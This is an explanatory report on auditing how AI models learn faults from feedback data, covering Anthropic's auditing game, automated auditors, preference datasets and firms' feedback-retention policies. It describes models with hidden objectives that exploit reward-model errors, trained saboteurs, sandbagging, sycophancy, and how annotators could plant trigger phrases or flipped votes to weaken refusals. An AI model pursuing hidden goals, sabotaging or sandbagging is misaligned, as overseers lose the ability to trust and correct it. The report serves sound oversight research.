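The rules barred Team 3 from using autoencoders, so it had to get its search terms from the model. The team wrote the start of an answer, such as "As I plan my response, I should remember not to mention", and had the model finish it hundreds of times. Some continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study of training with human feedback. The team planned to search the pretraining text for "reward model" and "Oxford study", and either search would have led directly to the planted documents.

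Another search succeeded first. The team had noticed two invented people, Carlos Mendoza and Jenna Wright, in an example from the reinforcement learning data. It searched the pretraining text for their names and found a planted document about a different Carlos Mendoza, because the AI models that wrote the texts tended to reuse names. A real audit could hardly count on such a coincidence. Marks and colleagues don't think it changed the outcome, since the team planned to run the other searches next.

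The researchers later tested how well searches work for someone who has only noticed some odd behaviours. Keywords describing the behaviours usually failed, though "Python" together with "CamelCase", a style of naming variables, succeeded. Semantic search did better with a description such as "recommending popular movies", but usually failed when the query was an example of the behaviour. An auditor who finds chocolate in a lasagne recipe could therefore search with the recipe and fail to find the relevant training data. Searching was easier in OpenAI's goblin inquiry because the odd word was also the search term.

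Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours and never found the cause. It came close at times, for example when it found that the model rated its own sycophancy 8.5 on average on a scale from 1 to 10. But it could not rule out the most mundane explanation, that the developer had trained the model directly to show each odd behaviour.

### How far the result applies to feedback records

The decisive documents, including the Oxford study, were in the pretraining text, which feedback records would not normally include. The fine-tuning data repeatedly showed the symptoms, such as chocolate recipes, but no team worked out the cause from that data alone. If a developer had kept all 80,000 fine-tuning examples and discarded the rest of the training data, the teams would not have had those documents.

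Fine-tuning was still part of the cause. Before fine-tuning, the model exploited the errors about as rarely as ordinary Claude 3.5 Haiku did. Fine-tuning without the planted documents produced much weaker habits. Both stages were needed to produce the fault, but only the documents contained a written explanation of it.

The teams also found leads in the fine-tuning data, including Carlos Mendoza. Team 2 found another in the supervised fine-tuning data, where the researchers had forgotten to remove a hidden scratchpad's tags from 44 of the 70,000 examples. The team used the tags to draw more odd behaviours out of the model.

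Fine-tuning records may be more dependable for ruling out explanations. Someone with the data could have looked for poems that end with a verse about themselves, found none, and concluded that the habit came from somewhere else. That would have ruled out the explanation Team 4 was stuck on. This works only if the records are complete, because a missing batch might contain such poems.

The game didn't test full feedback records. Marks and colleagues describe the reinforcement learning collection as prompts and answers chosen for their high scores, and don't list the scores among the data they supplied. The lower-scoring three quarters were missing, so a team could not compare high-scoring and low-scoring answers to the same prompt, as OpenAI did to link the goblins to a reward. Nobody knows whether the teams would have solved the game faster with the scores, or solved it from the scores alone.

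It is also unclear whether access to the training data made the difference. Team 4 lacked the weights as well as the data, and its members came from outside Anthropic, while the other teams were presumably more familiar with the company's models and tools. The best comparison is with Team 3, which had the weights but in practice only talked to the model, as Team 4 did. Unlike Team 4, it could then search the training data. This suggests that the data mattered, but the two teams also differed in their members and the time they spent.

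The test had only four teams, and two of them, Teams 1 and 2, began as one. The organisers split that team after a member in New York found the planted documents before most of the members in California were awake, so that the others could carry on. If the data had made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there would still have been a one in four chance that it was the team without data.

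Separating these factors would take an experiment that changes one of them at a time. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, offer a template. They vary an auditor's access to a model's internals, the number of questions it can ask, and its computing power, and measure the audit's success at each combination. The results depended heavily on the task. More questions and computing power mattered most for measuring whether a model treats two groups equally, while access to internals mattered most for catching a developer who reports false outputs. (The "data" in their title means answers to the auditor's questions, not training records.) They suggest also varying logs and documentation, but nobody seems to have done this yet.

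### Automated auditors

A human team can play the game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. An AI agent can start afresh each time, so researchers can run it repeatedly with different tools. Marks, trentbrick and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, gave the original game to an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its internal activity. Single runs uncovered the hidden objective 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many parallel runs raised this to 42%. The interpretability tools and semantic search of the training data were both key to the agent's success. These figures may slightly overstate the agent's ability, because the researchers had also used this game to develop it.

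The interpretability tools also depended on the data. The agent could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on text that included the planted documents, but failed with one trained without them. This fits Team 1's result, since its autoencoder had worked partly as a complicated way of searching the documents.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that can work without the planted text. One copy of the model learns to describe the model's internal activity in words, and a second copy learns to reconstruct the activity from those words, which pushes the first to write informative descriptions. With this tool and no training data, an automated auditor won between 12% and 15% of its games. Without the tool or the data, it won less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. Someone who has the weights therefore doesn't strictly need the training data, but an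 auditor that fails at least 85% of the time is a poor substitute for a searchable archive.

In the same research, automated auditors that could search only the pretraining text did better than those that could also search the fine-tuning data. Auditors with both tended to assume that the fault came from fine-tuning and mostly searched there. That assumption is sensible for many real faults, and it was half right even here. But auditors with only the pretraining text often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost at once. The result suggests that a larger archive needs better guidance about where to start.

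One real fault did lead back to fine-tuning data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language, such as Russian. Descriptions of its internal activity suggested that the model represented the user as a native speaker of that language well before it replied. The researchers suspected that some supervised fine-tuning examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched. This is better evidence for keeping fine-tuning records than anything in the game, because nobody had planted the fault. However, the published account doesn't report retraining the model without those examples.

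Later games have mostly tested things other than access to training data. In *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), an automated auditor investigated 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours between them, using 13 sets of tools, none of which included a search of the training data. With ordinary conversation alone, the auditor named the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had another model write many text openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

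Some of the *AuditBench* models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and others from example conversations. The document-trained models were easier to audit, and the best tool's gains came mostly from them. Marks and colleagues' model in the original game had also learned from documents, so its fault may have been unusually easy to find. Feedback teaches by example, so the models trained on conversations are a better guide to faults that come from feedback.

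Auditors can sometimes do without training data if they only need to know whether a model misbehaves. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a researcher had two hours to identify the saboteurs among five models, three of which had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work. The researcher classified all five correctly using about 2,100 test conversations generated by an automated agent. The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur. It had correctly flagged the incriminating conversations involving the other two, but the averages obscured them, much as they did individual changes in Yorke's grading experiment. The saboteurs made no attempt to hide. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) set a harder task, and auditors could not reliably tell which of five models underperformed on purpose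 under certain conditions. Neither game required auditors to find the training examples behind the behaviour, which is what feedback records are supposed to help with.

Outsiders now have the materials to study that question. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the original faulty model using Llama 3.3 70B, a model with downloadable weights, and released it with its training data. They used the same planted documents but replaced Anthropic's fine-tuning with training on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers, which are much closer to real preference comparisons. They didn't run an auditing game, but someone could run one by giving three groups of auditors the weights, and also giving one group the documents and another the pairs.

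### Tracing a behaviour to particular records

An auditor with every record still needs a way to find the ones that matter. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, describes a method that worked on real preference comparisons. During training on these comparisons, the open model OLMo 2 7B started complying with certain harmful requests that it had previously refused. Goodfire identified the comparisons responsible using a probe, a simple detector applied to the model's internal activity. Removing them and retraining significantly reduced the behaviour. OpenAI's goblin inquiry lacked this test of retraining without the suspect data. Goodfire could run it because the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which made the model, had published the comparisons. Ai2 argues that such openness lets researchers isolate the cause of a change by experiment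 instead of guessing afterwards.

Other behaviours have been much harder to remove by filtering the training data. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports trying probes, AI graders and several other standard methods on OLMo models, and for most behaviours none of them beat picking data at random. One behaviour was telling users "Your feelings are valid". Fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained both "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern", yet removing the 10% that the methods picked out didn't make the model say it less often. The methods did work when the researchers had mixed harmful data into harmless data themselves. Tests with planted faults may therefore overstate what auditors can do with records of ordinary ones.

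Flattery seems hard to isolate in training data. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) cites work by Blank and colleagues, who found that sycophancy was spread so widely across a set of preference comparisons that a probe could not filter it out without removing much of the data. GPT-4o's flattery of its users therefore probably didn't come from a handful of clicks that an auditor could find.

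Nautiyal's own experiment used rollouts from a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The model was first given ten examples linking the nonsense word "frobnitz" to the reply "QZXBT", and reinforcement learning then gave a bonus to some of the rollouts containing that reply. In an earlier version of the set-up, removing the boosted rollouts and retraining cut the rate of the planted reply by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of other rollouts changed nothing, which indicates that the records of the boosted rollouts contained the cause.

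Finding those records from the finished model was harder. Nautiyal tried several methods that compare the change each piece of training made to the model with the change that would produce the behaviour. Ranking whole training steps by the size of the change alone worked about as well as these methods. For individual rollouts, the results varied from run to run. On one trained model, a method scored 0.624 with one batch of answers and 0.526 with the next, where 0.5 is chance. A log of which rollouts had received the bonus would have identified them without any of these methods.

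Nautiyal could not go back to the original rollouts either, because the training logs held only hashes of them. A hash is a short code that can confirm whether a text matches but can't be turned back into the text. The study of individual rollouts therefore had to use new answers from a saved copy of the model.

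## Published preference datasets and the documents that describe them

Nautiyal's logs could show that a rollout had existed but not what it contained. When feedback data is published, anyone can read every answer and label, but few developers publish it. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) names Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek among the developers that release a model's weights. His list of those that also release the training data and code is shorter and includes Ai2, EleutherAI and Hugging Face. NVIDIA falls between the two groups, releasing much but not all of the data behind its Nemotron models. OpenAI and Anthropic sell online access to GPT and Claude but do not release the weights.

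### Three datasets and their gaps

Anthropic was more forthcoming in 2022, when it released HH-RLHF, about 170,000 comparisons that it had collected to make its research models more helpful and less harmful. Each entry is a pair of conversations, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". The files are grouped into batches that correspond to different stages of the model, with almost no other context. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) points out that the annotators could talk to the model about anything they liked. A malicious one could have planted a trigger phrase by preferring harmful answers whenever it appeared. The dataset has no annotator codes, so an outsider who suspects this can't pick out one person's judgments. Anthropic reported some demographic figures (68% of the annotators it hired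 were white), but nobody outside the company can connect them to the labels.

PRISM is a much richer dataset. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) use it to study differences between groups of annotators, and report that it contains 8,011 conversations with 1,396 people and covers 21 models. It names the model behind each answer and gives each participant a code that links to a survey of their background. Its makers collected it for research, not to train a product, so it cannot explain a fault in any particular model.

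Ai2 (2026) publishes the preferred and rejected answers in Dolci, the collection it used to fine-tune Olmo 3. It also publishes the training recipes, the tests and saved copies of the model from different points in training, so an outsider can trace a pair to the model it helped train. But no person seems to have chosen between the answers. Slides for Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, show two ways of making such pairs without human judges. In the recipe for Tülu 3, an earlier Ai2 model, 22 models supply answers and GPT-4o judges them. In a simpler recipe, an answer from a model with 3 billion parameters counts as better than one from a model half that size. *Olmo 3* also assumes that the larger model's answer is better in the pairs for its reasoning model.

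| What an audit needs | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Dolci |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and rival answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model that wrote each answer | Only roughly, by batch | Yes | Yes, at least from the recipe |
| Judgment in its original form | Chosen or rejected | A score for each answer | Chosen or rejected, by a rule or an AI judge |
| Who judged | Unknown | A coded participant, with survey answers | No person |
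| Model trained on the data | Research models that Anthropic never released | None | Olmo 3, with intermediate versions |

Ai2 advertises "full traceability" from *Olmo 3* back to its training data. The claim is fair for Ai2's own work, but the example answers for the *Olmo 3* reasoning model build on several other open projects, including OpenThoughts3 and a collection from NVIDIA. An auditor who wants to know why one of those examples exists also has to consult those projects' records.

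Newer releases may contain no preference comparisons. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, published on 1 December 2026, presents an agent that answers research questions by searching documents and is trained on scores for its answers. Ai2's list of released materials includes the weights, method, training software and simulated search environments, but not the rollouts or their scores. An outsider could generate new rollouts fairly cheaply because the agent searched a stored collection of web pages during training. In Ai2's experiments, search fees were $17.52 with the stored pages and $4,548 on the live web. The stored pages also stay the same between runs, but the new rollouts would still not be the ones used to train the released model.

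### What annotators rewarded

Nobody can usefully read 170,000 comparisons one at a time, so researchers have looked for ways to summarise them. Findeis and colleagues show a language model a single comparison and have it propose principles that might explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". They merge near-duplicates, have a model apply each principle to the comparisons, and keep the principles that most often reproduce the original labels.

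The researchers checked some of the more worrying principles against about 13,000 comparisons. Overly long answers won about 57% of the time on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two chatbots, and 58% in PRISM. Answers with numbered lists won 72% of the PRISM comparisons to which that principle applied, but it applied to fewer than a fifth of them. The researchers also looked into a finding by PRISM's makers that people born in one region ranked the model Mistral-7b unusually high. The principles suggested that this group liked concise answers. This is a sensible guess, but it rests on 30 comparisons, too few to set any aside for testing it.

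In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) analyze the difference between the two answers in each pair. They convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtract one list from the other, and train a sparse autoencoder to split the result into 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. A language model describes each feature after reading examples, with descriptions such as "uses emojis". The researchers then use a regression to estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning when length is held constant. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the features scored 0.672 at predicting the labels, averaged over seven datasets. A reward model scored 0.766, so the descriptions miss a fair amount of what annotators responded to.

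The datasets disagree about refusals. In HH-RLHF, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered an answer's chance of being preferred by 14 percentage points, while on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), refusing a request lowered it by 31. Developers often mix such datasets, and an auditor who knows their names but not their proportions can't tell whether the mix favored or discouraged refusals.

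The two methods can also give different impressions of the same data. Findeis and colleagues report that PRISM's annotators chose the answer that put neutrality ahead of information in 58% of relevant comparisons. Movva and colleagues find that the same annotators liked a neutral tone but marked models down by 14 points for refusing to express an opinion on controversial topics. These findings may be compatible, since an answer can sound neutral and still be informative, and only the second method controls for length. An auditor with just one of the summaries could easily misjudge what the annotators preferred, and would have to read some of the response pairs to find out.

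Both teams stress that they found correlations, and that the annotators may not have had these features in mind. A reward model can pick up any pattern that predicts the labels, including patterns no annotator intended, so a correlation gives an auditor decent evidence of what a model might learn but poor evidence of why a person chose an answer.

In Community Alignment, a dataset with coded annotators, answers that emphasised sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs, the reason appeared to be that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. Dislike of environmentalism seems a less likely explanation, since three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centre or left. A model trained on these labels could still learn to avoid sustainability where it is relevant.

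Some of those annotators also wrote down their reasons. Across 5,000 pairs, at least one active feature matched the annotator's explanation 60.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for features picked at random from the inactive ones. Labels alone therefore reveal some of the stated reasons but miss many others. A sentence of explanation from the annotator at the time would be easy to keep, even if people are not always good at explaining their choices.

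The preferences annotators can express also depend on the answers they see. PRISM and Community Alignment gave people the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM used answers from 21 models, which differed mostly in tone and in whether the model engaged with the question. Community Alignment had one model write four answers with deliberately diverse values, so the answers differed in content. If both answers flatter the user, annotators can't penalise flattery by choosing between them. Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, did find some variation in flattery in HH-RLHF, where agreement with the user's views was among the better predictors of which answer annotators preferred.

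### A safety fault traced through Dolci

To explain a fault in a model, someone has to train on the labels and see what changes. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) did this with Dolci in *Anatomy of Post-Training*. They first tried to predict from the preference pairs alone how training on them would change a model, and then ran the training.

They first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci's example answers, which gave them a "before" model. A sparse autoencoder then listed the features active in each answer of each pair, and the researchers grouped related features into clusters, for instance features to do with refusing. A feature counts as +1 if it appears only in the chosen answer, −1 if it appears only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. The average over a cluster is the pair's score, and the researchers compared

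Δ = average score in one group of pairs − average score in all the other pairs.

As an invented example, suppose the refusal cluster averages −0.20 among pairs about dangerous requests and +0.05 elsewhere. Then Δ is −0.25, and the labels discourage refusals in the group where a developer would want them. The researchers subtracted the average elsewhere because chosen answers may be longer, and longer answers tend to activate more features of every sort. They grouped pairs by the topics of both answers, without regard to which was chosen, because using that choice would have partly built the result into the groups. They also split the data in half and kept only the effects that had the same sign in both halves.

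The next step was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much the feature clusters changed (an R² of 0.9). Predictions about particular types of prompt were less accurate, with an R² of 0.58, partly because a type often made up only about 0.1% of the data. Bhalla and colleagues used Dolci's own prompts for this comparison, so the figures don't measure how well the predictions hold for what users ask.

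The prediction about refusals did hold when tested on outside prompts. On standard sets of harmful requests, the model complied more often after preference training, as did three other models of up to 70 billion parameters. Ai2's training also improved the models' general abilities. The models refused fewer harmless requests too, so the pairs seem to have made them less likely to refuse requests of any kind, which is partly what a developer would want.

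It is less clear why the pairs favoured compliance, but the way they were built may be responsible. If a large model answers a dangerous request and a small one refuses, a rule based on size marks the dangerous answer as better without anyone reading either response. Counting how often the refusals in these pairs came from the smaller model could test this. The count requires the model names and would take an afternoon with them.

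Correcting the fault was harder than finding it. Removing the suspect pairs helped less consistently than reward shaping, which subtracts a penalty from the reward for each answer:

new reward = old reward − λ × (strength of the unwanted feature)

A larger λ changes the model more, and can change it more than the data alone would. This was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones.

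The method also found faults that nobody would have thought to test for. One group of pairs made the model more flattering in conversations about speculative physics. Another group, which consisted of requests for fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish, made the model more likely to write such stories. Ai2 attributes this effect to Olmo, but the paper's measurements come from Llama 3.1 8B trained on Dolci. Bhalla and colleagues tried to prevent four of these narrow behaviours. Their best methods reduced all four on average, but the reduction was statistically reliable only for one, inventing links to resources on sensitive subjects.

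When the researchers removed the preference pairs relevant to the fan fiction, the model still became more willing to write it. They then found a much larger group of similar stories in the supervised fine-tuning data. An auditor with only the preference pairs would have found a real cause but missed what was probably a bigger one. Similarly, the model already scored high on tests of general flattery before preference training, which barely changed the score. Reward shaping could only return the score to about its earlier level.

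The results were simpler for a fault that the researchers planted. They rewrote the answers to 5% of Dolci's supervised fine-tuning prompts to mention goblins, and replaced 5% of the preference pairs with ones in which the chosen answer mentioned goblins. The resulting model brought up goblins in about half of its answers to a suite of test questions. This suggests that goblins in a few per cent of the data for GPT-5.5 would have been more than enough to make that model bring them up.

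Changing the labels can work better than removing the pairs. In the earlier experiment with OLMo 2 7B, Goodfire reduced the harmful behaviour by 63% when it removed the pairs that its probe had flagged, and by 78% when it kept them but swapped the "accepted" and "rejected" labels. This suggests that many of the labels were the wrong way round. Movva and colleagues did much the same with LMArena's votes. A reward model trained on the original votes picked the safe answer in 8.9% of safety tests, compared with 25% for guessing. After they reversed the 1,000 votes that most strongly favoured unsafe answers over refusals, it scored 46.2%, with no loss on other tests. They tested a reward model, so the effect on a finished chatbot might be smaller.

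*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measures what each piece of feedback contributed to a reward model. It uses a statistical method that estimates how a model would have differed without a given training example.

### Storing the reasons behind a label

All of these methods reconstruct the reasons for a label after it has been assigned. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, record the reasons during labeling. In their system, a language model answers ten small questions about a prompt and a response, such as what the topic is, whether the user wants step-by-step instructions, and whether the response is a refusal. Eight written rules turn these answers into one of five verdicts, ranked from "helpful compliance" at the top to "harmful compliance" at the bottom, and the response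 with the higher verdict is labeled as preferred. Anyone with the stored answers can recompute the label exactly without the model. By contrast, when Yorke reran an ordinary AI grader, about a fifth of the verdicts changed.

A reproducible label can still be wrong. Suppose a user asks how to dilute bleach to clean a bathroom, and the model classifies the question as chemistry, which the rules treat as a sensitive topic. Because the user wants a method, the rules class a useful answer as harmful compliance and a refusal as justified, so the refusal wins. An auditor can see that the rules don't distinguish safe instructions from dangerous ones, and can look for every other label with the same flaw. With an ordinary AI judge, the auditor would see only that the refusal had won.

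In a check on 200 prompts that people had also annotated, the language model failed to give usable output for eight, all of them harmful prompts about self-harm. Labels were therefore missing for the kind of prompt an auditor would most want recorded. The researchers then trained a model on 465 pairs labelled in this way. It refused 40.8% of harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones, down from 45.2%, and 85.0% of toxic prompts, down from 86.1%. The experiment was small, and the method suits judgments that can be reduced to a few yes-or-no questions. Ten such questions probably couldn't capture the quality of a poem.

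### Datasheets, Reward Reports and the Casper list

Researchers have also proposed standard documents that developers could fill in. *Datasheets for Datasets*, which Gebru and colleagues first circulated in 2018, is a questionnaire about a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, cleaning and intended uses. One question is whether the creators kept the raw data as well as the cleaned version. Reward Reports, which Gilbert and colleagues proposed in 2022, describe what a system is trained to maximise and why, and the developer updates them as the rewards change. Casper and colleagues list eleven items for companies to disclose, including how the companies chose annotators, what kind of feedback they collected, how they handled disagreement, and which failures they expected.

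The signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks that OpenAI added to GPT-4o makes a reasonable test of the three.

| Document | What it would have recorded about the clicks | What it would have left out |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Where they came from, how OpenAI filtered them and what they were for | Their weight in training, and their effect on the other signals |
| Reward Report | When and why OpenAI added them, and what it expected to happen | The scored answers, and any effect that nobody was looking for |
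| Casper list | The type of feedback, protection against poisoned data, tests of the reward model, expected failures | Their weight relative to the other signals, and the date of the change |

The Reward Report looks the most useful here, because the fault followed a change in rewards. It might not have prevented the fault, since OpenAI's test results had looked good and the entry for April 2025 would probably have described a successful update. But an auditor would still have had a dated statement of what the company expected, written before anyone knew the outcome. None of the three documents would have shown how strongly the clicks pushed the model towards flattery.

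The Casper list is also out of date, because it was written for cases where people judge the answers and a reward model learns from their judgments. A developer could fill it in for Dolci's preference pairs and have nothing to write under the selection of annotators, although the choice of the two models that wrote the answers took the place of human judgments. An updated list would add the name and version of any AI grader, its prompt, and the weight of each reward signal.

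Datasheets have become common among researchers who publish datasets, often in the shorter form of "dataset cards" on the hosting site Hugging Face. Reward Reports are less widely used. No maker of a leading chatbot appears to publish them, and OpenAI and Google described faults in their systems in ordinary blog posts and reports. Companies publish some items on the Casper list, such as test results and expected risks, in the documents that accompany new models. Casper and colleagues mention that the US Federal Trade Commission asked OpenAI similar questions, but only after problems with ChatGPT had come up. EU law has since made its own documentation form compulsory.

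### Publication or private disclosure

Publishing feedback records can expose more than users' messages. Survey answers like those in PRISM make it easier to identify participants. If a company later deletes someone's conversation, it cannot delete the copies that others have downloaded. Comparisons and annotator instructions also show competitors what the company wants its next model to do, and competitors could train on them directly.

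Misuse is a more awkward objection, because the methods that repair a dataset can also damage it. Someone who can find the 1,000 votes that most discourage refusals can also find the 1,000 that most encourage them, swap those, and train a model that refuses less. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that public details could help people build dangerous systems. They reply that a company can often describe its safety measures without revealing anything usable, and can otherwise show the details privately to auditors.

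Private disclosure addresses much of the worry about misuse and rivals and reduces the privacy risk, though the auditors still see people's messages. But it lacks some benefits of publication. Movva and colleagues compared seven datasets from different sources, and Goodfire found the physics flattery in data that Ai2 had published for anyone to use. Auditors working under an agreement are more likely to investigate faults that somebody already suspects.

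Preference pairs that models wrote and judged contain less personal information than users' clicks or annotators' scores, provided that the prompts didn't come from real users. A developer could publish those pairs, with the names of the models and the method used to produce them, and keep the rest of its feedback for auditors.

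## How long Anthropic, Google and OpenAI keep user feedback

Companies keep most user feedback private, and an auditor can examine it only while the company still holds it. Anthropic stores a rated conversation for up to five years and Google for up to three, while OpenAI doesn't specify a period. These figures come from privacy policies, in which companies tell users how long they may hold personal data. The policies don't require companies to keep ratings for any minimum time.

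### Current policies

When a user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer from Claude, Anthropic receives a copy of the entire conversation, including any custom style or preferences. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (16 March 2026), the company stores this copy for up to five years and removes the link to the user's ID, such as an email address, before using it. Anthropic doesn't combine the copy with the user's other conversations. It also leaves out raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user has pasted it into the chat. This protects the user but can make a rating impossible to interpret. If Claude misreads a spreadsheet in a user's Drive, the stored copy includes the answer and the thumbs-down but not the spreadsheet, so nobody can use the copy to check whether the answer was correct.

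How long Google keeps feedback depends on whether a person has reviewed the chat. Google keeps reviewed chats and feedback for up to three years, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), updated in June, and the accompanying FAQ, updated in July. It disconnects them from the user's account and keeps them even if the user deletes the activity. Reviewers judge whether answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones, so this material probably includes some corrections as well as clicks. Feedback that nobody reviews seems to follow the user's own settings, which delete saved activity after 18 months by default.

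OpenAI describes what it may do with a rating but not how long it keeps one. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), updated on 24 August, and *US privacy policy* (2026), updated on 18 May, use the same wording to commit the company to keeping personal data only as long as it needs to for its services or for other legitimate business purposes, such as safety and resolving disputes. When a user deletes a chat, OpenAI removes it within 30 days, with exceptions for security and legal reasons. A further exception, repeated in OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, covers chats that the company has already de-identified and separated from the account. OpenAI could therefore keep a rated conversation for decades under that exception, or delete it next month, without contradicting the policy.

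At all three companies, a rating can override an earlier privacy choice. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that the company may train on an entire rated conversation even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic has a similar exception for feedback, which Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* recorded in 2025. Google's exception covers the most data. If a user has turned off Keep Activity, the setting that saves chats, and then sends feedback, Google also receives the last 24 hours of chats, which may be unrelated to the feedback, along with any uploads and data from connected apps.

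| | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text that goes with a rating | The whole conversation | The associated conversation, plus 24 hours of chats if Keep Activity is off | The whole conversation |
| Longest stated period | 5 years | 3 years, once reviewed | None |
| Link to the account | Removed before use | Removed from reviewed material | Removed from some chats used in training |
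| If the user deletes the chat | Unclear for the feedback copy | Reviewed copy stays | Removed within 30 days, unless an exception applies |

Businesses have more control over feedback. Anthropic applies the same five-year limit to feedback from its commercial products and removes the customer's ID as well as the user's, but the owner of a company account can switch rating off. For developers who use OpenAI's models through its API (the interface for building them into other software), OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* describes a feedback button that is off by default and offers only a thumbs-down when an organisation enables it. An auditor could therefore use an archive of those clicks to find out what developers disliked, but not what they liked.

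### Changes at Anthropic

Anthropic used to allow itself to keep feedback and bug reports for ten years, the period given on its undated page *Data input controls and audit*. It announced the five-year period in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*. Its log of changes, *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, gives the effective date as 28 September 2025, which Anthropic later moved to 8 October.

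Anthropic announced, under the heading "Extended data retention", that it would keep ordinary chats for five years instead of 30 days if users let the company train on them. But the retention period for feedback appears to have halved, from ten years to five. The announcement doesn't make clear whether the shorter period applies to ratings from before the change, so Anthropic might delete a thumbs-down from February 2025 in 2030 or in 2035.

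Anthropic's pages also differ on how long it keeps feedback. *How long do you store my data?* gives the period as "for 5 years", which sounds like a fixed term, while its other pages use "up to". The privacy policy has also become looser. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, compared the versions from before and after 8 July 2026 and found that Anthropic had changed "will store" to "may store" when describing the conversation attached to a rating. The version dated 10 September kept the new wording, according to ConductAtlas' *Feedback storage of full conversation*. The change may only be legal caution, and Anthropic may well store exactly what it did before, but the new wording would allow it to store none of these conversations.

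From 9 June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* required the company to keep usage logs (prompts and outputs, not ratings) from its most capable models for 30 days to look for misuse, even for organisations whose contracts had ruled out any retention. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that in November Anthropic began letting enterprise customers keep these logs on their own servers. Thirty days is too short for most audits, and an auditor who wanted the logs would now sometimes have to ask the customer instead of Anthropic.

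### What a maximum period leaves open

For an auditor, the most useful figure would be a minimum, and none of the three companies gives a clear one. A company that deleted every rating after seven days would be within a limit of "up to" three years, and so would a company that kept a random tenth of them. If there is to be a minimum, it will have to come from a statute, a contract or a court. (A court did for a time order OpenAI to keep consumer chats that it would otherwise have deleted.)

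The maximum isn't entirely firm either. Anthropic may keep data longer once it has anonymised or de-identified it for research or statistics. Google may keep data longer for security, fraud prevention or financial records. An auditor therefore can't assume that a six-month-old rating still exists or that a six-year-old one has been deleted.

The policies also deal with users' personal data, but much of what an audit needs is other data, such as paid annotators' labels. OpenAI may send selected content to outside firms for annotation, but it doesn't say how long it keeps the resulting labels. It logs each time someone opens user content, so an auditor could see who read a conversation but not how they judged it. Google's three-year retention period covers reviewed chats and "related data", but it is unclear whether that includes the better answers its reviewers suggest.

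A privacy policy may also have no reason to mention reward scores. When a model answers a prompt that an employee invented, the rollout and its score may contain no personal data, so we can't tell from the policy whether the company keeps them. The same applies to the weights of the reward signals, the settings of each training run and the list of records used to train each model. OpenAI needed some of this information to find the source of the goblins, and it could keep all of it without affecting any user's privacy.

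The companies describe only loosely what they store with users' ratings. Anthropic lists "model settings" among the data it stores with feedback from commercial products, but not in its list for consumer products. Neither list mentions the exact version of the model that wrote the answer. Anthropic probably records the version, since it would be odd to collect ratings without knowing what was rated, but its policy allows records that an auditor couldn't connect to any model.

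When Anthropic's automated systems flag a consumer's chat as breaking its rules, the company keeps the chat for up to two years and the safety score for up to seven. Once the chat is deleted, an auditor could count the flags but could not check whether they were right. If Anthropic also kept reward scores longer than the text they rate, auditors would have the same problem.

### Storage limits and purposes under the GDPR

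The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a storage limitation principle, which lets companies keep data that identifies people only for as long as they need it for their purposes. The law doesn't set a number of years, so Anthropic chose five years and Google chose three. A regulator could ask either company to justify its choice.

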